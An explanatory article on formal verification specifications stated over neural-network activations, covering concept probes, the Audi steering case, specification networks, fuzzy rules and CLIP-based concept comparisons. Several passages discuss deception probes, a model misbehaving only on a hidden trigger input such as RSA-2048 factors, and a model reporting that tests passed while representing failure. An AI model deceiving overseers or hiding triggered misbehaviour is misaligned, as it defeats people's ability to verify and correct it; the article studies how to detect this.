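# Formal specifications over a neural network's internal activations

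## What an activation specification is and why anyone wants one

An activation specification is a formal statement about a neural network that refers to its intermediate values, called activations, as well as its inputs and outputs. Engineers write these specifications for a neural-network verifier, a program that mathematically proves properties of networks. They want to refer to activations because these sometimes track concepts people can name, such as a bend in the road or the toxicity of a message, which single pixels and characters do not. The subject draws on formal verification, which was used to check hardware and software before it was applied to neural networks, and interpretability, the study of what a network's activations represent.

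### Networks, activations and verifiers

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and computes a new list. Each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last list is the output. If the layers are g₁ to g_L, the output for an input x is g_L(… g₂(g₁(x)) …). The list that a layer computes for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. The layers after that one, which turn the activation into the output, are called the head.

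Most layers multiply the list by a matrix of learned weights, add constants, and apply a fixed function to each entry. The most common such function in verification research is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

A verification query asks whether a network behaves in some way on every input in a set. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses queries with an input condition and an output condition. The answer is SAFE if every input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets the output condition, and UNSAFE otherwise. Ordinary testing runs the network on a finite number of examples, but a query can cover a set too large to test one by one, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most one per cent in each pixel.

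So a verifier reasons about whole sets at once. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). One method pushes ranges through the layers. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that the output never exceeds 2. In fact the output never exceeds 1, because the two terms cannot both be positive, but the method can't prove this because it doesn't track how the terms are related. An exact method splits the problem into cases, according to which ReLU is at zero, and finds the true maximum of 1, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Both methods are sound, meaning that neither reports a property as proved when it is false on the covered set, the set over which the proof is supposed to hold. The range method does leave some true properties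 unproved. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the approximation errors build up with depth until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

### Why pixels and tokens are a poor language

A verifier needs both conditions in mathematical form, which is easy enough for tabular data. In an example from Elboher and colleagues, the third input to a credit-scoring model is the applicant's age, so a requirement about applicants under 50 becomes a constraint on x₃.

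Images have no such coordinate. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to prove that a driving network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road in the camera image bends strongly to the right. The steering condition is an inequality on the output, but nobody knows how to write the set of all images of right-hand bends as constraints on pixel values. The road may be wet or half hidden by a lorry, the curve may start anywhere in the frame, and almost any single pixel can take almost any value in some picture of a right-hand bend.

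The condition in the first half of the requirement is also necessary, because a network that never steered left on any image would be useless. Cheng and colleagues report that a verifier allowed to search every possible arrangement of pixels always returns counterexamples that look like nothing a camera would record, such as images without texture, and that experts reject them.

Most proofs about image networks establish local robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to the pixels of a given image changes the network's answer. This is useful, but it covers only images close to the given one, not a concept such as a bend. Elboher and colleagues try to extend it to requirements such as that a classifier should still recognise a bird when something covers its beak. The beak sits at different pixels in every photograph, so they use a language model to parse the requirement, an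 object detector to find the beak, and a small program to write a robustness query about masking those pixels. Each query still covers only one photograph. It also depends on the detector, which in their tests on bird photographs found the right region in 55 per cent of cases with its best single setting, so even a specification written over pixels may rest on a learned component that is often wrong.

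The problem is worse for text. A robustness property needs some notion of a small change, and a language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Changing "now" to "not" can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase that shares almost no tokens with the original can keep its meaning. Kezins and colleagues call defining a workable and meaningful neighbourhood in token space an open problem. For a property like deception, even the finished output may not be enough to tell whether the property holds. The sentence "all the tests passed" can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what information the model had represented when it produced the sentence.

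### Reading a concept from an activation

An activation specification represents a concept with a reading, which is a number computed from the activation. There are several ways to compute a reading.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict whether a concept is present. To train a linear probe, they label inputs, run each through the network, record the activation a at a chosen layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the probe's reading, w·a + b, is high when the label is "present" and low otherwise.

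A concept direction is a vector that points the way activations move as the concept gets stronger. The reading is how closely an activation aligns with this vector, often measured as the cosine of the angle between the two. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) observe in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* that finding a direction normally requires hand-annotated examples, and that a network may entangle its concepts so that no such direction exists.

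In a network with a concept bottleneck, one layer has a unit for each named concept, and the layers after it receive only those units' values. The reading for a concept is the value of its unit. This method requires labels for every concept and a network designed this way.

A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite order, learning features before anyone names the concepts. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A feature is one unit of that dictionary, and its value is the reading. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

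Most of these readings take only a layer or two to compute, so a verifier can treat them as extra layers attached to the network and analyze each reading together with the output.

### Three forms of specification

Let a be an activation, S the covered set of activations, r(a) the reading, t a threshold and h the head.

A specification can use the concept as a condition: for every a in S, if r(a) ≥ t, then the output h(a) is safe. This form fixes the road example by replacing the words "the road bends strongly to the right" with a classifier on the network's late activations. The verifier searches S for an activation that the classifier classifies as a strong right bend but for which the head steers hard left. If there is none, the property holds on S. Only the last few layers need analysis, which makes the problem far smaller, since a driving network may have millions of neurons. If S contains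 all the activations that inputs can produce at the chosen layer, a proof over S covers the inputs as well. It is hard to choose an S that contains all of them without making it so large that the proof fails.

A specification can bound a concept's score by requiring that r(a) < t for every a in S. This condition does not involve the network's output. For example, it could require that a deception probe's score stay below its threshold for every input of a certain kind. If the covered set is a set of inputs, the verifier also has to work through the early layers, from the input up to the probe, where loose bounds do the most harm.

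The closest thing to this in the work described so far works in the opposite direction. Kezins and colleagues study guardrail classifiers, which screen the messages going into or out of a language model for harmful content. They enclose the last-layer activations of known harmful prompts in a region and ask whether the classifier's score stays above its threshold throughout that region. The score is the classifier's own output, not that of a separate probe, and the property could equally be read as a condition in which membership of the region stands for "harmful". But the mathematical task is the same as for a bound, which is to find the worst value that a number takes anywhere in a region of activations.

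A specification can also make a concept a required reason for an output. In an example from Mangal and colleagues, for every covered input, if the network outputs "truck", then the reading for wheels must exceed the reading for ears. The implication now runs from the output back to the reading. Mangal and colleagues want to know whether the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons, and they treat such comparisons as formal explanations of a decision. This form needs no threshold because it compares two readings, but the readings must be on a common scale.

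Their definition of "satisfies the specification" doesn't fix the set of inputs it covers, which may be the whole input space, a region of it, or a set of test images. In the last case, "this classifier satisfies the specification" is a test result and proves nothing about unseen inputs.

### Where the idea came from

The road example comes from Cheng and colleagues at the car-parts supplier DENSO, the research institute fortiss and Audi, who presented their method at a design-automation conference in 2020 and applied it to a network that Audi had developed. Formal verification of neural networks was already an active field, and reviews had discussed what its specifications should look like. But according to Cheng and colleagues, nobody had addressed how to characterise a set of images. Researchers had mostly kept to properties such as local robustness, for which the problem does not arise.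 Cheng and colleagues wrote the missing input condition over the network's activations because it was practical to do so.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, approached the same idea because of a different concern. By early 2018 some of them were arguing that good average performance on the training data would not be enough for powerful systems, since a single failure might do irreversible damage, and were calling for worst-case guarantees. They worried less that a system would blunder in an unfamiliar situation than that it would keep acting competently toward a goal nobody intended. They considered verification alongside adversarial training (in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause failures and the model is trained on them) and transparency (the ability to look inside the model). They saw two difficulties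 with verification. Proofs about complicated models are very hard to get, and it was unclear what to prove, which at first seemed the worse problem. They also suggested letting the adversary control part of the model's internal computation as well as its inputs, but recognized that an adversary with too much control can force a failure that would never arise naturally.

Relaxed adversarial training, described in an essay in the repository *relaxed-adversarial-training* (evhub, 2019), addresses inputs that nobody can construct during training. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that no one is publicly known to have factored. An adversary cannot write that input down but can describe it, and an overseer can then judge how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. Under the essay's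 proposal, an acceptable model would ideally guarantee non-deception, among other things. The scheme depends above all on transparency, because an overseer who cannot see how the model works cannot verify what it would do on inputs that do not yet exist.

The alignment researchers did not propose putting a threshold on a probe and proving that activations stay below it. They had no particular measurement in mind, and they said openly that the transparency tools they needed did not exist. But their work gave people a reason to want such a proof for a property like deception, whereas the driving engineers had wanted one for bends in the road. By 2026 the two motives overlap. Kezins and colleagues use methods from the verification field, and they object that red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, rules out only the attacks people tried. Alignment researchers make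 the same objection to testing in general.

### From a reading to a concept

In all three forms, the verifier proves something about r(a), which is a number. To apply that proof to bends, deception or wheels, we must also assume that the number is high when, and only when, the concept is present. This assumption is the concept link. Cheng and colleagues state it explicitly in their method as "perfect generalization", which means that a classifier that answers correctly on all of its training examples also answers correctly on every possible input. No verifier can check this, because that would require a definition of a right-hand bend, and the classifier was needed because there wasn't one.

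The link between a concept and its reading can fail in two ways. A miss is a case in which the concept is present but the reading stays below its threshold. Under the condition form, if the probe misses a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image and the network may steer left on it. A miss is worse under the bound form, because the proof establishes only that the reading is low, so a deceptive model that the probe misses satisfies the specification. A false alarm is a case in which the concept is absent but the reading exceeds its threshold. It does little harm under either form. The verifier has more to prove and may fail, but whatever it does prove still holds. False alarms do more harm when the specification requires a reason for an output. If the reading for wheels also rises when the image contains tarmac, the network can classify something as a truck because of the road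 beneath it and still meet the specification.

A proof about a deception probe's score can be correct and still provide no evidence about deception. For example, a probe whose weights and constant are all zero gives every activation a score of zero, so a verifier can instantly prove that the score stays below a threshold of 1 on any covered set. Actual probes and features fall somewhere between this one and a perfect one. The value of a proof about them depends on how well they track what they are meant to detect, which has to be established with labelled examples and experiments.

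## Defining the concept with a classifier trained on activations

Cheng and colleagues train a classifier on the network's activations for labelled images, since people can easily recognise a concept such as a right-hand bend in a photograph. They tried this on Audi's driving network, a standby system that takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should head for and the direction it should face. The images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and from different lanes.

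### From labelled images to a query

The engineers train the classifier much as they would train a probe, using activations from a layer close to the output and a person's "yes" or "no" for each image. But the classifier is a small neural network instead of a linear function, and it must output 1 for every training image labeled "yes" and 0 for every one labeled "no". Training it does not change the driving network.

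They then use linear inequalities to describe the unsafe outputs, such as a steering value too far to the left, and search with the verifier for an activation that triggers the classifier and produces an unsafe output.

A made-up head with two inputs shows what the verifier has to do. The activation is (a₁, a₂), with both entries between 0 and 1. The steering output is a₂ − a₁, where positive values mean left and anything above 0.5 counts as far left. The classifier outputs "right bend" when a₁ − 0.5a₂ is at least 0.3. In that case a₁ is at least 0.3 + 0.5a₂, so the steering output is at most 0.5a₂ − 0.3, which never exceeds 0.2 because a₂ is at most 1. The head therefore cannot steer far left on anything the classifier accepts as a right bend. It can still steer straight, as it does at (0.8, 0.8), where a₁ − 0.5a₂ is 0.4 and the steering output is 0.

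No image appears anywhere in this argument, and none is needed. The lemma behind the method is that if no activation at the chosen layer triggers both the classifier and an unsafe output, then no image does so either. Suppose some image did. It would have an activation at that layer, and both the classifier and the head compute their results from this activation alone, so the verifier's search would have included it. The earlier layers determine which activations actually occur, but a proof about all activations covers those too. (If some connections skip the layer, the activation has to include whatever they carry.)

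The converse of the lemma does not hold, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network is faulty. In the example, the verifier finds the activation (0.8, 0.8), but without the earlier layers it cannot determine whether any image produces it.

In its basic form, the lemma also requires a search through every possible vector, which is usually too many. Without the limits of 0 and 1, the activation (5.3, 10) would count as a right bend and give a steering output of 4.7, far to the left. The verifier therefore needs a smaller covered set. For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues built one from the training images' activations. That set may not contain every activation the network can produce, so they use a run-time monitor that warns when an activation falls outside it.

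### What the Audi experiments showed

The last layers of the Audi network use only ReLU and batch normalisation, which after training just rescales and shifts each entry. This made an exact method feasible. Cheng and colleagues turned the query into a mixed-integer linear programme, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, a variable that is either 0 or 1 indicates whether the output is zero.

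They proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right, as long as its activations stay inside the set built from the training images. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight on such roads, and they suspect that the main reason is the network itself.

The failed proof has other possible explanations. The verifier may have found an activation that no image produces. The classifier may also mistake some straight roads for right bends, and steering straight is correct there. And the property may be too strict, since a gentle bend calls for steering that is nearly straight. The far-left property is much less sensitive to these problems, because a network has to be badly wrong to violate it. Cheng and colleagues don't report the right-bend classifier's error rate on new images, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

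The researchers never got as far as running the verifier on some other properties. For example, the classifier they trained to detect traffic in the adjacent lanes was barely more accurate than chance.

### Choosing the layer

Cheng and colleagues explain this failure with the information-bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that turns a large input into a small output gradually discards whatever the output does not depend on. The Audi network outputs a point and a direction. If it computes these from the shape of the road and ignores other cars, its last layers need not represent those cars, and a classifier trained only on those layers may be unable to detect them. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report the obvious test of training the same classifier on an earlier layer to see whether it improves.

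If the explanation is right, the classifier's failure also shows a limitation of the driving network. Consider the requirement "if there is a car in the left lane, do not steer left". A head whose input contains no information about the car must give the same output whether or not the car is there, so it can meet the requirement only by never steering left in such a scene, even when the lane is empty. Cheng and colleagues therefore expect that someone could find a real violation of this kind of property by collecting more images or making small adversarial changes to existing ones.

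An earlier layer may still represent the other cars, but choosing it makes the proof harder. The head then contains more layers and ReLUs, so an exact verifier may have far more cases to examine. The activation usually also has more entries, which makes it harder to describe a covered set that is neither too large nor too small. It makes sense to train the classifier at several layers and use the latest one at which it still works on images it was not trained on.

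This layer differs from concept to concept. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, attached classifiers for five body parts to two networks that detect objects in photographs. In the larger network, Mask R-CNN, they read eyes, legs and ankles from layer 3 and arms and wrists from layer 4. In EfficientDet D1, they read ankles from layer 4, eyes and legs from layer 5, and arms and wrists from layer 6. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, note that simple visual concepts may appear mainly in early layers and fade later. A specification that combines several concepts has to start from the earliest layer at which any of them is read, so including one simple concept, such as a colour, can mean that the verifier has to analyse most of the network.

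### A separate network that reads the image

A classifier that reads the image directly removes the need to choose a layer. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) train a separate "specification network" to detect the concept. If g detects stop signs and f controls the car, the requirement is that for every image x, if g(x) is "yes", then f(x) is "decelerate". This requirement refers only to inputs and outputs, so it is not strictly an activation specification, but it also uses a learned classifier to define the concept and depends on the same kind of concept link.

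Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not make the same systematic errors. They imagine companies publishing such networks for others to use, or regulators and testing bodies supplying them as official references.

The verifier now has to analyze two complete networks at once. Xie and colleagues write a constraint for every neuron in both networks and pass them to Marabou, an existing verifier that they extended to handle several networks in one query. To keep the verification manageable, they used very small networks and, in most experiments, shrunken images. Their traffic-sign classifiers took 16-by-16-pixel images and had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the matching specification networks had three hidden layers of 5 neurons each.

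Xie and colleagues used these to check whether a general classifier outputs a given class whenever a detector trained for that class outputs "yes". The query covered every possible image, including noise. All the traffic-sign classifiers satisfied the property, which they attributed to the low resolution of the images. On handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every run except one, which reached the 30-minute limit. The traffic-sign result could be trivial, because a detector that never outputs "yes" would also satisfy the property, just as the all-zero probe satisfies its bound.

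Xie and colleagues also used an autoencoder as a specification network to exclude unrealistic images. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly on inputs unlike its training data. They required a digit classifier to be confident, but applied this requirement only to images that the autoencoder could reproduce closely. The classifiers still failed, but the counterexamples were far more meaningful. Without the autoencoder, many counterexamples were random noise, and none looked close to the original data.

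*Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, an outside commentary from appliedAI, says that the formula grows in proportion to the size of the networks and that only rather small networks can currently be verified. Verification time can grow much faster than the formula because of the number of ReLU cases. The commentary adds that defining, training and verifying the reference networks is also difficult.

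### Linear classifiers and half-spaces

A linear classifier that takes an activation as input adds the least work for the verifier. Such a classifier usually passes its sum, w·a + b, through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a confidence between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid always increases, a threshold on the confidence is equivalent to a threshold on the sum. For example, a confidence above 0.5 corresponds to w·a + b above 0, and a confidence above 0.9 corresponds to w·a + b above about 2.2.

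The activations that satisfy such an inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With two entries, the boundary is a line, such as a₁ − 0.5a₂ = 0.3 in the steering example. With a thousand entries, it is a flat surface of 999 dimensions, but a single linear inequality still describes the half-space. The concept therefore adds no ReLUs or cases to the verification problem. Cheng and colleagues use a small neural network as their classifier, which can have a curved or jagged boundary but adds its own ReLUs.

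Half-spaces are also easy to combine. If "red" and "octagonal" are linear readings at the same layer, the activations that count as both lie where their half-spaces overlap. To check the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", the verifier searches this overlap for an activation that the head does not classify as "stop sign".

Dankworth and Schwalbe propose rules of this kind in a position paper that contains no experiments. They mainly want to use the rules to attack networks, by searching for the smallest change to an image that breaks a rule. An ordinary attack on a stop-sign classifier only has to make the output wrong, and it may do so by making the sign look less red. An attack on the rule has to change the output while keeping both concept readings high, so fewer results count as a success. Dankworth and Schwalbe hope that examples found this way will be more useful for retraining.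 But an example that breaks the rule may show a fault in a concept reading rather than in the network's reasoning, as when the change turns the sign grey and the reading for red stays high.

Dankworth and Schwalbe also sketch how to handle concepts attached at different layers. The method starts near the output and works backwards one layer at a time, tracking the region from which a violation is still possible. At each layer where a concept is attached, it intersects this region with a half-space. They expect this to be efficient. Each intersection takes little computation, but going backwards through a ReLU layer can split one region into many, so experiments are needed to show whether the method saves time on a large network.

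### Rules with degrees of truth

A threshold treats a confidence of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Fuzzy logic keeps the difference by letting statements have any truth value between 0 and 1, and it needs new definitions of "and" and "implies" to do so. In Łukasiewicz logic, one of several versions that Schwalbe and colleagues compare, the definitions are:

- A and B = max(0, A + B − 1)
- A implies B = min(1, 1 − A + B)

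Suppose that for some image the reading for red is 0.9, the reading for octagonal is 0.8 and the network's confidence in "stop sign" is 0.3. Then "red and octagonal" has the value 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, and the whole rule has the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the network's confidence rises to 0.7 or more, the rule is fully true. With ordinary logic and a threshold of 0.5, the original image breaks the rule, since both concepts are present and the stop sign is not. The value 0.6 is a degree of truth, not a 60 per cent chance that the network is right. Other versions of fuzzy logic give other values. Product logic, where "and" means multiplication, gives about 0.50 for the original image if "A implies B" is defined as "not A, or B".

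The choice of logic can hide violations. If a rule has four concepts in its condition, each with a reading of 0.7, all four would count as present under a threshold of 0.5. In Łukasiewicz logic, their combined value is max(0, 2.8 − 3) = 0, so the rule counts as fully true whatever the network outputs. A proof that the rule's value never drops below some level would therefore not show that the network's output is correct in such cases.

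Fuzzy rules are also harder to prove than rules with thresholds. The Łukasiewicz definitions add confidences that have each gone through a sigmoid, which a ReLU verifier can only approximate, although it can represent the definitions' max and min exactly. The sigmoid can be removed when a rule puts a threshold on a single reading, as shown above, but not when it adds two confidences. Fuzzy rules have an advantage in attacks, because the search can use small changes in the readings to choose a direction.

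Despite the word "verification" in their title, Schwalbe and colleagues tested their rule on images rather than trying to prove it, so their results apply only to those images. The rule was that heads and limbs belong to a person. At each point of a photograph, linear classifiers gave a confidence for each of five body parts, and the detector's output gave a confidence for "person". High confidence for an arm without high confidence for a person around it suggests that the detector has overlooked someone. On EfficientDet D1, one setting of an alarm based on this rule caught at least 98 per cent of the images with such errors, and at least 60 per cent of its alarms were correct.

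Fuzzy logic helped mainly when the alarm threshold was left untuned. At the default threshold of 0.5, ordinary logic had an F1 score of 0.42 and the best fuzzy version had 0.59. The F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With the best threshold for each, the scores were 0.75 and 0.76.

The body-part readings behind these results were imprecise. Schwalbe and colleagues scored the overlap between the marked and labelled regions on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.06 for ankles in EfficientDet D1 to 0.42 for eyes in Mask R-CNN. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, which were circles and lines drawn automatically around annotated joints. Such readings can still be useful in an alarm, because catching some errors is better than catching none, but they would be a poor basis for a proof.

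### What each choice costs

All of these methods need labelled examples, but some need more than others. A linear classifier has few weights to fit, so it needs relatively few labels, and sometimes existing annotations are enough, as with the body parts. Its concepts can also be reused in several rules, since "red" helps to define many traffic signs. A classifier for a whole condition, such as "the road bends strongly to the right", needs new labels for every new condition. A specification network needs the most labels because it has to learn to process images from scratch, ideally using images that the network under test has never used. However, it keeps working when that network changes. A classifier trained on activations may stop working when the network is retrained, as Dankworth and Schwalbe warn, so someone has to retrain the classifier too or keep the layers below it fixed.

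The verifier's work also increases from linear readings to neural classifiers to specification networks. A linear reading at a late layer adds one inequality to a small problem, and a neural classifier at the same layer adds a few neurons. A specification network adds a second network and requires the verifier to include all the early layers of the original, which the layer lemma would otherwise make unnecessary. That is why Cheng and colleagues could work on a real driving network while Xie and colleagues had to use networks with a few dozen neurons.

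A classifier trained on a network's activations can miss a concept in the same images where the network misses it, because both depend on the same early layers. More labels may not fix this. Suppose the early layers of a driving network fail to detect a stop sign covered in snow, so that the late activation is the same as for an empty road. Any classifier that reads this activation will miss the sign. The proof then doesn't cover the image, and the car can drive past the sign without violating the specification. A separate specification network with its own training data might still detect the sign, and the verifier could then report a real violation.

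For other properties, people want this dependence. Whether a language model represents that the tests failed while it writes that they passed depends on the model's own activations, which a separate network that reads only the text cannot access.

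## Defining the concept with image-text embeddings or a concept bottleneck

Every classifier described so far learned its concept from labelled images. Mangal and colleagues avoid the labelling by taking their concepts from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a very large number of captioned images. CLIP contains one network for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a vector of the same length, called an embedding. Training made the embeddings of an image and its caption point in nearly the same direction.

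### A concept direction from captions

This training lets CLIP classify photographs without any labelled examples of the classes. Someone writes a caption for each class, such as "an image of a truck", and CLIP picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine with the photograph's embedding. Mangal and colleagues apply the same procedure to concepts. For "metallic", they put the word into several dozen caption templates, producing captions for photographs, sketches and blurry pictures of a metallic object. Each wording gives a slightly different embedding, so they average the embeddings to get the concept direction. The cosine between this direction and an image's embedding is the reading.

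Adding a concept therefore takes a few words instead of a set of labels. The method works only if CLIP represents the concept well, and Mangal and colleagues would not try to verify a property about a concept that CLIP represents poorly. Because captions describe what a picture shows, the method is better suited to visible concepts such as wheels and ears than to something like deception.

### The specification language

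Users write the specifications in a small language called Con_spec, which has two basic predicates. The strength predicate, con₁ > con₂, is true of an input when the reading for the first concept exceeds the reading for the second. The predicate predict(c) is true when the network classifies the input as c. Users can combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The truck requirement from the first section becomes predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears.

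A further predicate, hasCon(con), means that an input contains a concept. It is shorthand for a series of comparisons and is true when the concept's reading exceeds that of every other concept on a list. A user can then require that an image with metal and wheels but no ears be a truck or a car. If the list contained every concept, however, no image could have both metal and wheels, because each reading would have to exceed the other. The requirement would then hold trivially. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually limit the list to concepts irrelevant to the input, which someone has to choose beforehand.

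Comparing the readings for two concepts requires no threshold, but it does not show that either concept is present. A frog has neither wheels nor horns, yet for any photograph of a frog, one of those concepts will have a higher reading than the other unless they tie.

### Translating activations into CLIP's space

CLIP's readings come from its own image network, but the network to be verified is a different one. A verifier could analyse both together, as Xie and colleagues do with their specification networks, but CLIP's size makes this impractical. Mangal and colleagues instead map the activations of the network under test into CLIP's space. For an image with activation a, the mapped vector is Ma + d, where the matrix M and the vector d are chosen to minimise the average squared distance between Ma + d and CLIP's embedding of the same image over the training images. This requires images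 but no concept labels. The reading for a concept is the cosine between Ma + d and the concept direction.

Both the reading and the output now depend on the input only through a, so the verifier can leave out the network's earlier layers, as in the method of Cheng and colleagues, and also CLIP's image network.

### Why the comparison is linear

A cosine is not a linear function, because it divides by the lengths of the two vectors. Comparing two cosines removes this difficulty. Write z for the translated activation Ma + d, ‖z‖ for its length, and q₁ and q₂ for the two concept directions. Then con₁ > con₂ means

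z·q₁ / (‖z‖ ‖q₁‖) > z·q₂ / (‖z‖ ‖q₂‖).

The length of z appears on both sides and is positive, so multiplying by it gives

z·u > 0, where u = q₁/‖q₁‖ − q₂/‖q₂‖.

Putting Ma + d back in place of z gives

(Mᵀu)·a + d·u > 0,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. M, d and u are all known before verification begins, so this inequality has the form w·a + b > 0. In other words, a strength predicate is a linear probe whose weights come from captions and a fitted map instead of labelled examples. The verifier can treat it as a half-space like any other.

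Suppose the direction for wheels is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for ears is (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. Then u is (−0.2, 0.2), and wheels > ears holds whenever the second entry of z is larger than the first. For z = (1, 2), the cosines are about 0.98 for wheels and 0.89 for ears. Doubling z changes neither cosine, which is why the comparison can ignore the length of z.

The length ‖z‖ remains in the condition when a single cosine similarity is compared with a threshold. If the cosine for wheels must be at least 0.3, the condition becomes z·q/‖q‖ ≥ 0.3‖z‖. The set of activations that meet it generally has a curved boundary, so a solver for linear constraints could only approximate it.

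### The case study on photographs

Mangal and colleagues tried the method on ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes such as truck, cat and frog. The network classified 96.73 per cent of the test images correctly. They gave the solver only the network's last layer, which computes ten class scores from an activation of 512 numbers with a linear function. An activation is therefore classified as "truck" when it satisfies nine linear inequalities, one for each other class. Each query is a linear programme and took at most a few seconds to solve.

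People had already marked 18 attributes on the RIVAL10 photographs, and Mangal and colleagues used these labels to decide which properties to check. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70 per cent of the class's training images. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and 12 irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 predicates, such as wheels > wings. The ten classes together have 522 predicates. In a real application, domain experts would write the predicates and nobody would need to label images.

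The fitted map accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of test images (R² = 0.786). To check whether the readings made sense, the researchers measured how often each predicate held on test images of its class. For trucks and cars, the rates were consistently high except for predicates involving text, and readings taken through the map behaved much like CLIP's own. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that the readings are good.

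The check covers classes, though, and the specifications are about concepts. The embedding of a truck photograph might be close to "wheels" only because trucks and wheels appear in the same captions, even if the wheels are out of the frame. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests for this by comparing images of the same class with and without a given concept. On three datasets, CLIP often scored images without the concept higher than images with it, and the failure rates were 40 to 50 per cent, close to chance. If the same is true on RIVAL10, a proof of predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears may establish only that activations classified as trucks look more like vehicles than like animals, which could be true of a network that doesn't represent wheels.

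For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only the predicates that held on more than 95 per cent of the training images, since these were more likely to be meaningful and provable. They also needed a covered set, because most vectors of 512 numbers correspond to no meaningful image. For this they used boxes, in which each entry of the activation stays between the lowest and highest values found in some group of images. For each class, one box enclosed all the images the network assigned to that class, and a tighter box enclosed only those it assigned correctly. They also split each class into groups of images with similar patterns of neuron activity and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

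When a property failed, the solver found the activation in the box where the wrong concept outscored the right one by the largest margin. For every property, this margin was smaller in the box of correctly classified images than in the box of all images assigned to the class. Overall, the boxes around groups had even smaller margins. The properties held only in small regions, which Mangal and colleagues compare to local robustness proofs. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes satisfied every property, but each contained a single activation, so running the network once on that image would have shown the same thing.

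They repeated the exercise with CLIP itself as the classifier, using boxes centred on the mean embedding of each class. Every property failed, even when the box reached only a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean in each entry. The largest margin was around 0.3 for these boxes and grew to about 6 for boxes eight times as wide. (Two cosines can never differ by more than 2. The margins can be larger because the solver uses the linear form, which leaves out the division by the length of z.)

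Mangal and colleagues found that the failures were often due to noise in the box, meaning activations unlike those of any real image.

### Sound with respect to the concept map

Mangal and colleagues describe their verification as "sound only with respect to" the concept map, the function that assigns a reading to each concept name. The proof covers the readings, and showing that those readings match the named concepts requires separate evidence. In this method, a fault in the captions, CLIP or the fitted map can cause a mismatch.

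Two of their photographs illustrate the problem. CLIP correctly classifies the first as a plane, but ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. Translating ResNet18's activation into CLIP's space and comparing it with CLIP's captions also gives "ship". The second photograph shows a ship, which CLIP again classifies correctly, while ResNet18 and the translated activation both give "frog". A perfect map would have reproduced CLIP's embedding and therefore CLIP's answer.

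Several of the same researchers later explained such cases differently in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025). They say the map may be accurate and the fault may lie in ResNet18's earlier layers, which give the plane an activation like a ship's. Of the 163 test images that ResNet18 misclassified, CLIP classified 145 correctly. For 61 of those 145, the translated activation led to a different class from CLIP's own embedding, and they attribute these errors to the earlier layers. For the other 84, it led to the correct class, so they attribute those errors to the head.

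They tested this method by scrambling a few weights in known places. After damage to the head, it attributed 4,571 errors to the head and 101 to the earlier layers. After damage throughout the earlier layers, it attributed 4,271 errors to them and 405 to the head. But after damage to only one block of the earlier layers, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head. A translated activation that still gives the right class is therefore weak evidence that the earlier layers are sound.

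If the earlier layers are at fault, specifications that require a reason have a serious weakness, because the reading and the output go wrong together, as with the snow-covered stop sign. Hu and colleagues made small changes to test images to make the network misclassify them. Among the altered images that it classified as trucks, most of the truck predicates held. The network therefore met requirements such as predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears on photographs of things other than trucks.

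### Run-time checks and erased concepts

Mangal and colleagues suggested checking their specifications while a network is in operation. Each check then concerns one actual input, so no covered set is needed. Hu and colleagues tried this with the same network and map. For each class, they recorded which of the 324 comparisons between the 18 concepts usually hold when the network is right, and which usually hold when it is wrong. Their monitor raises an alarm when the comparisons for a new input are more like those recorded for errors than those recorded for correct answers. It needs only the map and the stored caption embeddings, so it avoids running CLIP on every input, which would take too much computation.

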